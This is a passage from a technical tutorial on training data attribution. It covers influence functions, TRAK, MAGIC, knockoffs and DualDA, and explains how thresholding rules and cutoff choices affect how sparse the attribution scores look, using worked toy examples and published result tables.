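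They showed why H⁻¹ matters with a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Leaving it out makes every training image of a 7 appear to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, including many that the full calculation identifies as harmful.

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, so Koh and Liang do not compute it in full. They approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the target's gradient through repeated steps, each requiring about as much computation as one gradient. The score of each training example is then a single dot product. For logistic regression on MNIST, they deleted each of the 500 most influential examples in turn and retrained, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. They ran a similar check on a convolutional network, but continued training from the existing parameters after each deletion, so this check does not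 test whether the formula predicts the result of retraining from scratch.

The derivation assumes that the average loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and that training reaches it. Neural networks break this assumption in several ways:

- Some changes to the parameters leave the loss as it was. The curvature in those directions is zero, so H has no inverse.
- Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and the curvature can then be negative. If the 0.25 above were −0.25, the formula would multiply the push by −4 and predict a large movement in the wrong direction.
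- There are many minima. A network retrained from a new random start can end up at a different one, whereas the formula describes only a small shift of the present one.

The usual remedy for zero and negative curvature is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, but the scores then depend on the constant.

### TRAK

Park and colleagues replace the network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good formula for leave-one-out effects. Their method, TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), does this in four steps, then sets small scores to zero in a fifth.

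**Linearize the model.** The output is the log-odds of the correct class,

$$f(x;\theta) = \log\frac{p(x;\theta)}{1-p(x;\theta)},$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. This is close to the margin, but it compares the correct class with all the wrong ones together. The usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is exactly the loss of a logistic regression with two classes, however many classes the network has. Near the trained parameters θ*, a straight-line approximation to the output on any example z is

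$$f(z;\theta) \approx f(z;\theta^*) + g(z)^\top(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad g(z) = \nabla f(z;\theta^*).$$

The network is now a linear model whose input is the gradient g(z) instead of the pixels. The approximation is good only if retraining on slightly different data leaves the parameters fairly close to θ*.

Each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, often millions. Park and colleagues project each gradient g(z) down to k entries by computing φ(z) = Pᵀg(z), where P is a matrix of random draws from a normal distribution, with one row per parameter and k columns. A theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss implies that this approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, up to a common scale that cancels in the next step. They used k = 20,000 for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. On a subset of CIFAR-10 containing only cats and dogs, the LDS rose and then fell as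 k increased. They suspect that a smaller projection also suppresses some noise.

**Apply a one-step Newton formula.** Newton's method looks for a minimum by fitting a quadratic curve to the loss at the current point and jumping to the lowest point of the curve. Start from the logistic regression fitted to all the data, delete example i, and make one such jump. The output on the target falls by about

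$$\tau_i = \frac{\varphi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\varphi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i).$$

Here φᵢ is the projected gradient of training example i, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to its correct class. Φ is the matrix with the φᵢ as its n rows, R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and hᵢ is the example's leverage. Park and colleagues found that they could leave out R and the leverage, which gives

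$$\tau_i = \varphi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\varphi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

For example, suppose k = 2 and the training set has 100 examples with φᵢ = (1, 0) and four with φᵢ = (0, 1). The target has φ(x) = (1, 1), so it resembles all of them equally. If pᵢ is 0.8 for every example, each of the 100 common examples gets a score of 0.2/100 = 0.002, and each of the four rare ones gets 0.2/4 = 0.05. If pᵢ were instead 0.99 for one of the rare examples, its score would drop to 0.0025, because an example that the network already fits well barely changes the parameters.

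The matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ does the same job as the inverse Hessian. In fact, Park and colleagues point out that the influence function leads to the same formula if the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, takes the place of the Hessian. They also tested how much each part of the formula contributes, using the cats and dogs:

| Version of the formula | LDS |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.499 |
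| With the leverage put back | 0.499 |
| With R put back | 0.403 |
| Without 1 − pᵢ | 0.391 |
| Without (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ | 0.056 |

Without the matrix, the scores are almost useless. The derivation also includes R, but putting R back makes the scores worse, so the final formula is based partly on the derivation and partly on trial and error.

**Average over models.** Scores from a single network partly reflect its seed. Park and colleagues therefore train M networks, each on a different random subset of the training set, and combine them:

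$$\tau_i = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\varphi_m(x)^\top(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m)^{-1}\varphi_{m,i}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_{m,i})\Big).$$

The subscript m marks quantities computed from network m. Using different subsets helps with near-duplicates, since some subsets contain only one of the copies. The averaged score also comes closer to measuring an example's typical effect across many random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang's difference of averages does.

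Averaging across networks makes a large difference. On cats and dogs, one network gave an LDS of 0.096, while 100 gave about 0.5. Saving each network at several points during training gives most of the benefit with fewer training runs. On CIFAR-10, 20 saved versions from each of five runs gave 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

### TRAK's accuracy and cost

To measure the LDS, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of each training set and trained five models on each half. The times are for one A100 graphics processor, and the TRAK results include the final thresholding step.

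| Dataset | Method | Models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence function | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| ImageNet | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.1445 |
| ImageNet | Influence function | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 |

For ImageNet, TRAK takes two days of computing and datamodels take a year. Datamodels can overtake TRAK with more computation, since they keep improving as the number of models grows. The table shows that TRAK gives much better results for the computation used when only a few models are available.

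The comparison puts the influence function at a disadvantage because Park and colleagues computed it only for the network's last layer. Including more layers made the calculation fail or run out of memory. When they also restricted TRAK to the last layer, its LDS on CIFAR-10 with 100 models fell from 0.413 to 0.120.

TRAK's LDS is still low, partly because of seed noise in the retrained models. At the noise level Vary and colleagues estimated for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, an LDS of 0.271 would be about 0.35 without this noise. Even then, TRAK's predictions would explain only about an eighth of the variation between random halves.

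### Differentiating through the whole training run

The influence function describes what happens at a minimum, which training may never reach. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead differentiate the training run. They give every training example a weight wᵢ, normally 1, that multiplies its gradient whenever it appears in a batch. The output on the target is then a function of these weights, and the score of example i is the derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ.

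The calculation starts with how the output depends on the final parameters, then goes back through training one step at a time. At each step, it computes how much each example in the batch affected the output through that update. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over all the steps. The derivative is exact because the calculation doesn't approximate the Hessian or use projection.

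MAGIC also estimates a different quantity from TRAK and datamodels, which estimate the average effect of a deletion over many possible seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, then estimate how that particular network would have turned out if some of its training examples had been missing. Retraining then has no seed noise, so its outcome can be predicted almost perfectly.

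The MAGIC paper tested the method's predictions by deleting random 1% subsets of the training set and retraining. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas TRAK's had the wrong order of magnitude. The LDS doesn't measure this difference, which matters for finding decisive sets.

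These figures aren't comparable with TRAK's 0.271, which comes from deleting half the training set and averaging over seeds. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is deleted, because a derivative describes only small changes. An LDS of 0.96 on random deletions also doesn't guarantee similar accuracy for the deletions that flip a prediction, which change the output far more.

Ilyas and Engstrom name two other limitations. Each target needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the network, or about 15 minutes for one CIFAR-10 image. All 10,000 test images would take more than 100 days on a single processor. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need adjusting first. A simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the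 result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the network learned in those steps.

### Attribution to a distribution of models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible networks, and estimate how deleting an example changes the whole distribution of outputs. The change in the mean is the leave-one-out effect defined earlier, and it is also the kind of change that the LDS measures. But a deletion can change the spread as well. In a small regression problem, they found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Similarly, a target's average margin could stay positive after a deletion even though many individual runs misclassify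 it.

They estimate the new distribution by training several networks and adding a predicted shift to the parameters of each. To get the shift, they follow the effect of a deletion forwards through training. Let r be the shift so far from deleting example i, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Averaged over random batches, each step changes r to

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta H)\,r_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\nabla L_i ,$$

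where I is the identity matrix. If training settles down, r stops changing when Hr = ∇Lᵢ/n. Solving for r gives H⁻¹∇Lᵢ/n, which is the shift in the influence function.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. They assume instead that training settles at a local minimum, with suitably shrinking steps and a few conditions on the curvature there. The influence function also misses any part of the shift that lies in flat directions. Their proof still justifies the method better than the original derivation does, at least for networks trained for long enough.

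The evidence on accuracy is more limited. For a small network that predicts concrete strength, the influence function's predictions had a correlation of about 90% with those from differentiating through training. This compares two estimates rather than checking either against retrained networks. Some distributional predictions were checked by retraining, including on MNIST, where they correctly identified digits whose removal made the output less variable.

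Their approach also changes how to read failed tests of influence functions. Earlier researchers had found that the scores poorly predict the result of deleting one example and retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because random variation between training seeds obscures the effect of a single deletion.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues are sceptical of fixing the seed because, in ordinary training, deleting one example can move later examples into different batches, and small differences can grow until training produces a very different network. Ilyas and Engstrom set the weight of a deleted example to zero, which leaves the batches unchanged, and require smooth training to keep small differences from growing. Which approach is better depends on whether the goal is to explain one existing network or to know what usually happens when a network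 learns from this data.

### Why almost no raw score is exactly zero

The lasso penalty produces the zeros in a datamodel. TRAK has no penalty in its first four steps, and its raw scores are dense, meaning that nearly every training example gets a non-zero score, even if only a few have any real influence. Each score is the dot product of two long vectors, multiplied by 1 − pᵢ, which is almost never exactly zero.

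Projection alone would cause this. If two gradients of length 1 have a dot product of exactly zero, then after a random projection to 20,000 dimensions, rescaled to preserve lengths on average, their dot product is typically about 0.007 in magnitude. Estimation adds more noise because the scores come from a limited number of networks, each with its own seed and subset. MAGIC has neither source of noise, but its scores should also be dense because every example changes parameters that all later training steps use.

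Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images each have a true influence of 0.1 on a target, the others have none, and each estimated score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 50 influential images are still easy to identify, because the largest score produced by chance would be only about 0.04. But the absolute values of the errors add up to about 400, compared with 5 for the real influences. The top 50 scores therefore make up about 1% of the total absolute score, when their true share is 100%.

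If the standard deviation were 0.05, the ranking would also be less accurate, because about 1,100 images with no influence would score above 0.1 by chance, while only about 25 of the 50 influential images would. Averaging over 25 times as many networks would bring the standard deviation back down to 0.01 if the networks' errors are independent. It would not remove errors that all the networks share, such as those from the straight-line approximation.

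Even with the smaller error, predictions from the raw scores would have a correlation of only about 0.30 with the true outputs of networks trained on random halves of the training data, because each prediction adds up some 25,000 small errors. Keeping the top 50 scores and setting the rest to zero would raise the correlation above 0.99.

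## Choosing which scores to keep

Keeping the top 50 scores worked well in that example because it was built so that 50 images mattered. With real scores, nobody knows the number beforehand, so the analyst has to choose a rule for setting small scores to zero and its cutoff. Both choices affect how sparse a prediction looks and how many deletions it seems to take to flip it.

### Hard thresholding, soft thresholding and the top k

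From here on, λ is a cutoff applied to finished scores. Hard thresholding sets every score up to the cutoff to zero and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$H_\lambda(\tau_i) = \begin{cases} \tau_i & \text{if } |\tau_i| > \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Soft thresholding, which the lasso penalty performs on the weights of a datamodel, also moves the remaining scores towards zero by λ.

A third option is to keep the k scores with the largest absolute values. This is hard thresholding with a cutoff set separately for each target, just below its k-th largest absolute score.

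Here is what each rule does to the toy example, where the margin is 1.00:

| Rule | a | b | c | d | e to j | Predicted margin without a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.25 | all under 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Hard, cutoff 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Soft, cutoff 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Top 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

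With soft thresholding, the additive model misses the flip. It predicts that the network still gets the target right without a and b, and gets it wrong only if c is deleted too. If the raw scores were right and r helpful examples all passed the cutoff, soft thresholding understates the effect of deleting them by at least rλ, so the error grows with r.

### Why soft thresholding can still help

Park and colleagues took soft thresholding from the statistician David Donoho's 1995 work on removing noise from signals. In this argument, each estimated score is a true influence plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If most true influences are zero, most scores are only error, and setting them to zero makes the whole list more accurate.

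The cutoff should then be about as high as the largest score that chance alone would produce. Giacobino, Sardy and colleagues (2015), in *Quantile universal threshold for model selection*, describe a rule that Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed in 1994. For n scores, it sets

$$\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

If none of the n examples had any influence, the probability that this cutoff removes every score would approach 1 as n grows. For 50,000 training images and σ = 0.01, the cutoff is 0.047.

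This justifies a cutoff, but not the subtraction, since hard thresholding removes the same scores. The subtraction helps when an image has no influence but passes the cutoff by chance. Hard thresholding keeps the image's whole error, which is larger than λ, while soft thresholding keeps only the small part above λ. Soft thresholding therefore does less damage when the cutoff is too low.

In the earlier example, 50 influential images each have a true influence of 0.10, with σ = 0.01, so deleting all 50 would lower the margin by 5.0. The correlations below are between predicted and true margins across random halves of the training set.

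| Cutoff | Correlation, hard | Correlation, soft | Predicted drop without the 50, hard | Predicted drop without the 50, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.047 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

At a cutoff of 0.03, about 135 images without influence pass by chance. Hard thresholding leaves an error of about 0.033 for each of them, and soft thresholding reduces it to about 0.003. Soft thresholding therefore gives a much better correlation, but it also predicts a drop that is 30% too small. At a cutoff of 0.047, almost no images pass by chance, so subtracting the cutoff only makes the predictions worse.

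The LDS would not reveal this harm because it ignores scale. If the margin in this example were 2.0, deleting 21 of the influential images would flip the prediction, but we would estimate 38 from scores soft-thresholded at 0.047.

One remedy is to use soft thresholding only to decide which examples to keep, and then estimate their influence again. Giacobino and colleagues describe this two-step approach for the lasso, in which the penalty is used to select variables and the formula is then refitted with only those variables and no penalty. This shrinks the large weights less. For TRAK, the equivalent would be restoring the raw scores of the examples that passed the threshold.

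Restored scores are biased too, because an example is more likely to pass the cutoff if its error is positive. Suppose σ is 0.05 instead of 0.01 and the cutoff is 0.10. About half of the 50 influential images pass, and their raw scores average 0.14, although their true influence is 0.10. Estimating the scores again from a new set of networks would avoid this bias.

### Choosing the cutoff that predicts best

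Park and colleagues choose the cutoff by cross-validation. They compute the scores, try a range of cutoffs, and keep the one that gives the highest LDS on a set of trained networks. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes the LDS and similar measures as "prohibitively expensive" for tuning attribution methods. TRAK avoids the extra computation on CIFAR-10 because its networks have already been trained on different random subsets, so the same networks can be used both to compute the scores and to test the cutoffs.

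Park and colleagues tune the number of scores to keep, k, and use the same k for every target. For each target, they find the λ at which soft thresholding leaves exactly k non-zero scores. In the toy example with k = 2, λ would be 0.30, which reduces a's score to 0.30 and b's to 0.15. The predicted margin after removing both a and b is still 0.55, so the thresholded scores contain no decisive set.

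They cross-validated k on CIFAR-10 whenever they had at least 20 networks. With only 20 networks, choosing a separate k for each target would hardly be possible. A rank correlation over 20 subsets has a standard error of about 0.23 when there is no association, which is nearly as large as TRAK's LDS of 0.271. Averaging over many targets makes a shared k easier to choose. Ilyas and colleagues had enough models to tune their penalty separately for each target.

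On ImageNet, Park and colleagues set k to 1,000 without tuning it. They chose this value because an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images on average. This seems to assume that most of the images that influence a target come from its own class, and that most images in that class influence it. Yet the 1,000 scores include negative ones, and the images with the most negative scores usually belong to other classes. The same ratio of k to class size would make k about 3,800 on CIFAR-10.

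The best cutoff for prediction may also be a poor one for identifying which examples matter. Giacobino and colleagues showed this with simulated regressions in which they knew which variables had real effects. In one, 10 of 1,000 variables had real effects, with 100 observations. They compared a conservative form of cross-validation with their own rule, which sets the penalty just high enough that, if no variable had any effect, the lasso would discard them all 95% of the time.

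| Rule for the penalty | Real effects found | Share of selected variables that were false | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 76% | 61% | 0.39 |
| Noise-based rule | 20% | 0% | 0.66 |

Cross-validation predicted better and found more of the real effects, but most of the variables it selected had no effect. False selections reduce prediction accuracy only slightly if their weights are small. They matter more to someone who wants to inspect the selected training examples one by one.

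### Why thresholding helped on only two of four tasks

Park and colleagues found that soft thresholding improved the LDS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on the cats and dogs or on QNLI, a task in which the language model BERT decides whether a sentence answers a question. They tested TRAK's other components without thresholding, so those tests do not show how much thresholding contributes.

Their explanation is that a prediction may depend on fewer examples when there are more classes. This is plausible. Suppose the margin on a target depends only on examples from its own class and the class it most resembles. With two classes, those examples are the whole training set, so a cutoff has nothing to remove. With ten equally large classes, they are 20% of the training set, and with a thousand, 0.2%. Training set size alone cannot explain the results, since Park and colleagues used 50,000 training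 examples for QNLI, as many as CIFAR-10 has.

But thresholding also helps more when the scores are noisier, even if the true influences are equally sparse. With 100 networks and no thresholding, TRAK had an LDS of 0.413 on CIFAR-10, 0.516 on the cats and dogs and 0.589 on QNLI. Thresholding helped only on CIFAR-10, where the LDS was lowest. Seed noise in the retrained networks explains some of the difference in LDS between tasks, and noisier attribution scores may explain some of it too.

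Feldman and Zhang's results also fit the explanation poorly. They found high-influence pairs for 8.9% of CIFAR-100's test images but only 2.9% of ImageNet's, although ImageNet has ten times as many classes. Their measure picks out large single influences, so this evidence is indirect.

Four tasks are too few to separate sparsity from noise. A better test would keep all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but merge the ten classes into two, animals and vehicles. It would also use enough networks to make the scores about equally precise in both versions. If the number of classes matters, thresholding should help less with two classes than with ten.

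The improvement on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is some evidence that many of the small scores there are mostly noise. It does not show how many examples a prediction depends on, because the choice of k sets the number of non-zero scores in advance. Park and colleagues justify keeping only k non-zero scores by citing the sparsity of datamodels, whose exact zeros came from the lasso penalty.

### What a shared k costs

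Using the same k for every target is a compromise, because targets may depend on very different numbers of training images. For example, an unusual photograph might depend on four training images, each with an influence of 0.40, while a photograph of a plane against a blue sky might depend on 400, each with an influence of 0.01. Let σ be 0.002 for both, and let k be 100.

| Target | Influential images | Influential images kept | Other images kept | Their combined influence | Combined influence after soft thresholding |
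|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual photograph | 4 | 4 | 96 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| Plane | 400 | 100 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.12 |

For the unusual photograph, the scores are still accurate, but 96 of the 100 images on the list are there by chance. Using the length of the list to measure sparsity would overstate the number of influential images by a factor of 25.

The result is much worse for the plane. To get down to 100 scores, soft thresholding has to remove 300 influential images, so the cutoff is higher than most of the true influences and the 100 remaining scores shrink to almost nothing. If the margin is 2.0, deleting 201 of the influential images flips the prediction, but the thresholded scores contain no decisive set. Hard thresholding would keep the 100 scores at full size, but they add up to only about 1.3, which is still less than the margin.

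A shared cutoff would do better here than a shared k. Donoho and Johnstone's rule gives a cutoff of λ = 0.0093 for both targets. This keeps all four influential images for the unusual photograph and about 250 of the 400 for the plane, with almost no others. The same cutoff works for both targets because I gave them the same σ.

 With real scores, σ can differ from one target to the next, so each target needs its own estimate of the noise.

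### Keeping a fixed share of the total

Another option is to keep the largest scores until they make up a chosen share of the total absolute score. The number of examples then varies with the target. In the toy example, an 85% share keeps a, b, c and d, and a 90% share keeps six examples.

This rule is meant to account for most of the estimated influence, but it fails when the scores are dense and noisy. In the example with 50 influential images and σ = 0.01, errors make up almost all of the total, so a 90% share would keep about 32,000 images. The rule makes more sense when the scores contain little noise or another rule has already removed most of the noise.

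The number of non-zero scores and the distribution of their sizes are still worth recording. *STRIDE* (2026) estimates scores with a lasso and tracks both, using the number of non-zero scores to check that the lasso is working well.

### Setting the cutoff from the noise

A cutoff based on noise is meant to limit how many examples are kept by chance. TRAK provides a rough estimate of σ for each score, because each network gives its own version of the score. The standard deviation of these versions across M networks, divided by √M, estimates the error of their average, but it leaves out any error that all the networks share.

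To apply the rule that Giacobino and colleagues propose to a datamodel, we need to estimate how the lasso would behave if no example had any effect. One way is to shuffle the recorded margins among the trained models, which breaks any link between a margin and the subset that produced it. For each of many shuffles, we find the smallest penalty that sets every weight to zero, then take as the cutoff the value that 95% of those penalties fall below. This cutoff is strict because it limits the chance of even one false selection when no example has any effect, and in the simulation above it missed 80% of the real effects.

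### Knockoffs

Tolerating a few false selections makes it possible to find more of the examples that do affect the prediction. Lin and colleagues use knockoffs, a statistical method that adds fake variables to a regression to see how often chance alone produces a large weight.

1. Give every training example a fake counterpart, its knockoff. For each trained model, draw at random whether the knockoff counts as "in" or "out", with the same inclusion rate as the real examples. The knockoff never enters the training set, so it cannot affect the model.
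2. Fit one lasso to the real and fake variables together.
3. Compare each example's weight θᵢ with its knockoff's weight θ̃ᵢ:

$$W_i = \max(\theta_i, 0) - \max(\tilde\theta_i, 0).$$

4. Find the smallest cutoff t for which

$$\frac{\text{number of examples with } W_i \le -t}{\text{number of examples with } W_i \ge t} \le q,$$

and keep the examples with Wᵢ of at least t. Here q is the share of false selections that the user will accept.

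If an example has no effect, its weight is as likely to be smaller than its knockoff's weight as larger, so Wᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive values are due to chance.

Suppose the values in the toy example are 0.52 for a, 0.41 for b, 0.24 for c, 0.06 for e, 0.04 for h, −0.03 for g, −0.05 for i and zero for the rest. With q = 0, the cutoff must be above 0.05, the size of the largest negative value, so the method keeps a, b, c and e. With q = 0.25, the cutoff can fall to 0.04, because one value is at or below −0.04 and five are at or above 0.04, a ratio of 0.2. This adds h to the list. Example d is never on the list because this version selects only helpful examples.

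Lin and colleagues used q = 0 in their main experiments. Their formal guarantee is that the number of false selections, divided by the sum of the total number selected and 1/q, has an expected value of at most q. This is trivial at q = 0, because 1/q is infinite and the ratio is always zero. A coin-tossing argument gives a more informative bound. The rule goes down the list from the largest absolute value of Wᵢ and stops at the first negative value. For each example without an effect, the sign of Wᵢ is like a fair coin toss. The expected number of heads before the first tail is one, so the rule makes at most one false selection on average.

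This matches the results of the test with 20 planted images, where the method found about 12 of them and made fewer than one false selection on average. The table compares the lasso alone with the lasso plus knockoffs, for models trained from scratch.

| Test | Precision, lasso alone | Precision, with knockoffs | Recall, lasso alone | Recall, with knockoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset, 10 subtly altered images | 84.0% | 96.1% | 100% | 100% |
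| CIFAR-10, 20 images with a red square | 79.9% | 95.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 images with a red square | 88.3% | 96.9% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Handwritten characters, 10 users with false labels | 98.9% | 100% | 84.4% | 78.9% |

Knockoffs raised precision by up to 15 percentage points and lowered recall by at most 6.5. When Lin and colleagues raised q in the test with 50 planted images, recall rose slightly and precision fell a lot. To find planted examples, they used the largest lasso penalty whose error was within one standard deviation of the lowest, but to estimate Shapley values they used the penalty with the lowest error.

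Knockoffs need a record of which examples each of many retrained models learned from, so they do not work directly on TRAK's scores. They also test whether an effect exists, not whether it is large. In the toy example they keep e, which is not in the smallest decisive set. If almost every training image has some tiny positive effect, then hardly any selection is false, and training more models will keep making the list longer.

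### Using the uncertainty of each score

Some recent work estimates how uncertain each score is, which could give every target its own cutoff. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* traces the idea of treating a score as a random variable to work by Nguyen and colleagues in 2023. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) computes certified intervals, mainly for TRAK, that bound how far a score can move if the distribution of the training data shifts by a limited amount. Keeping only the scores whose interval excludes zero would guard against such shifts, but not against the error from using too few networks.

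*Daunce* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a score whose noise is partly known in advance. It fine-tunes many slightly perturbed copies of a network and measures the correlation, across the copies, between the loss on a training example and the loss on the target. With 100 copies, the correlation between two unrelated losses would typically be about 0.10 or −0.10, and the largest of 50,000 such correlations would be about 0.4. A cutoff of 0.4 would then suit every target. That cutoff would be too low if some copies were better than others overall, because all the losses would rise and fall together. Correlations are also not in units of the margin, so their sum does not predict how many deletions would flip a prediction.

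Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, call a training example influential if a statistical test can easily tell models trained with it from models trained without it. They use two harmful examples to show the problem with relying on average effects. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1%, but only one time in ten. The average effects are equal, so a cutoff on the average would keep both or neither, although only the first removal has a reliable effect.

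They argue that, because training consists of many similar steps, one number is enough to describe how well the test can do. This number, μ, is the distance between two bell curves of equal width, measured in standard deviations. If the test raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a real difference with probability β, then

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, μ is about 2.5. That is a reasonable cutoff for one suspicious example. Applied to 50,000 examples, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce up to 2,500 false alarms. Reducing these to about one would take a cutoff of about 5.

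Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without each example, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from the gradients within a single run. They used this estimate to find planted examples that shifted the opinions in the output of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

Since μ is measured in standard deviations, a cutoff means the same thing for every target. But μ compares each example's effect with the variation between training runs, which can be much larger than any single example's effect. Fifty examples with a μ of 0.2 each would all fall below a cutoff of 2.5, but if their effects add up, deleting all 50 would move the output by ten standard deviations.

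## Methods whose scores are sparse from the start

Thresholding starts with a score for nearly every training example and sets most of the scores to zero. The alternative is to replace part of the network with a simpler model whose output is a sum over a few training examples, so all the others score exactly zero. The replaced part is usually the last layer. The earlier layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer multiplies these by a matrix of weights to produce the logits.

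### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to write the last layer as a sum over the training set. Let fᵢ be the features of training example i, f(x) the features of the target, and w_c the last layer's weights for class c. Retrain only the last layer, and add to the average loss a penalty of γ times the sum of its squared weights. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel, which gives

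$$w_c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ic}\, f_i, \qquad a_{ic} = -\frac{1}{2\gamma n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\, \text{logit}_c}.$$

The target's logit for class c is therefore the sum of a_ic fᵢ·f(x) over the training examples, and each term is one example's score. To explain an existing network, Yeh and colleagues fit the new last layer to the network's own outputs instead of the labels. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, the fitting took less than a minute, and the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's outputs.

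These scores are dense. If the last layer is trained on the labels with cross-entropy loss, an example's coefficient for its own class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the layer gives to that class. The coefficient can be tiny but never reaches zero.

### DualDA

Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024), in *DualXDA*, get exact zeros by changing the loss. Their method, DualDA, replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that penalizes a training example only if its margin is below 1. If mᵢ is the margin of training example i, the new weights W minimize

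$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ 1-m_i).$$

The weights are again a sum of training features, but now the coefficients depend on the margin:

- If mᵢ is above 1, all of the example's coefficients are zero.
- If mᵢ is below 1, the coefficient is C for the example's own class, −C for the wrong class with the highest logit, and zero for the rest.
- If mᵢ is exactly 1, the coefficient for its own class lies between 0 and C, and the coefficients for the wrong classes add up to minus that amount.

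The examples with non-zero coefficients are the support vectors. As before, an example's score for class c is a_ic fᵢ·f(x), and the scores add up to the new model's logit, which should be close to the network's.

Suppose C is 0.1 and the target is a photograph of a wolf. Four training images might get these scores for "wolf":

| Training image | Margin | Coefficient for "wolf" | fᵢ·f(x) | Score |
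|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical wolf | 2.3 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Half-hidden wolf | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Fox that resembles a wolf | 0.4 | −0.1 | 6 | −0.6 |
| Fox that resembles a collie | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The typical wolf is the most similar to the target but scores zero, because the classifier already labels that wolf correctly by a wide enough margin. DualDA's lists therefore consist of borderline cases. Yolcu and colleagues suggest that a different kind of classifier might select more representative examples.

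Like the lasso penalty, C is set by the analyst and largely determines how many scores are non-zero. No coefficient can exceed C in size, so if C is very small, the weights are small, almost every margin is below 1, and almost every training example is a support vector. As C rises, fewer examples are enough to build the weights, and the rest move past a margin of 1.

### Results on Animals with Attributes 2

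Yolcu and colleagues compared DualDA with eight other methods on a ResNet-50 trained on Animals with Attributes 2, a set of animal photographs. For 2,000 test images, they computed every training image's score for the predicted class and added up the scores from the largest down. With C = 0.1, DualDA gave all of the attribution to the top 0.1% of the training images. With C = 0.00001, it spread the attribution slightly more widely than representer points did. Koh and Liang's original algorithm for influence functions spread it especially widely, as did TracIn, which adds up products of gradients from several points in training. All of these scores describe the same network, so the differences in sparsity come from the methods.

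DualDA had the third-highest LDS of the nine methods. This ranking favors DualDA because it uses the best value of C for each test, and because TRAK was run with only one network but needs many to do well. More importantly, DualDA's LDS on this dataset rose as the scores became less sparse, so the setting that puts all of the score on 0.1% of the images does not best predict the results of retraining.

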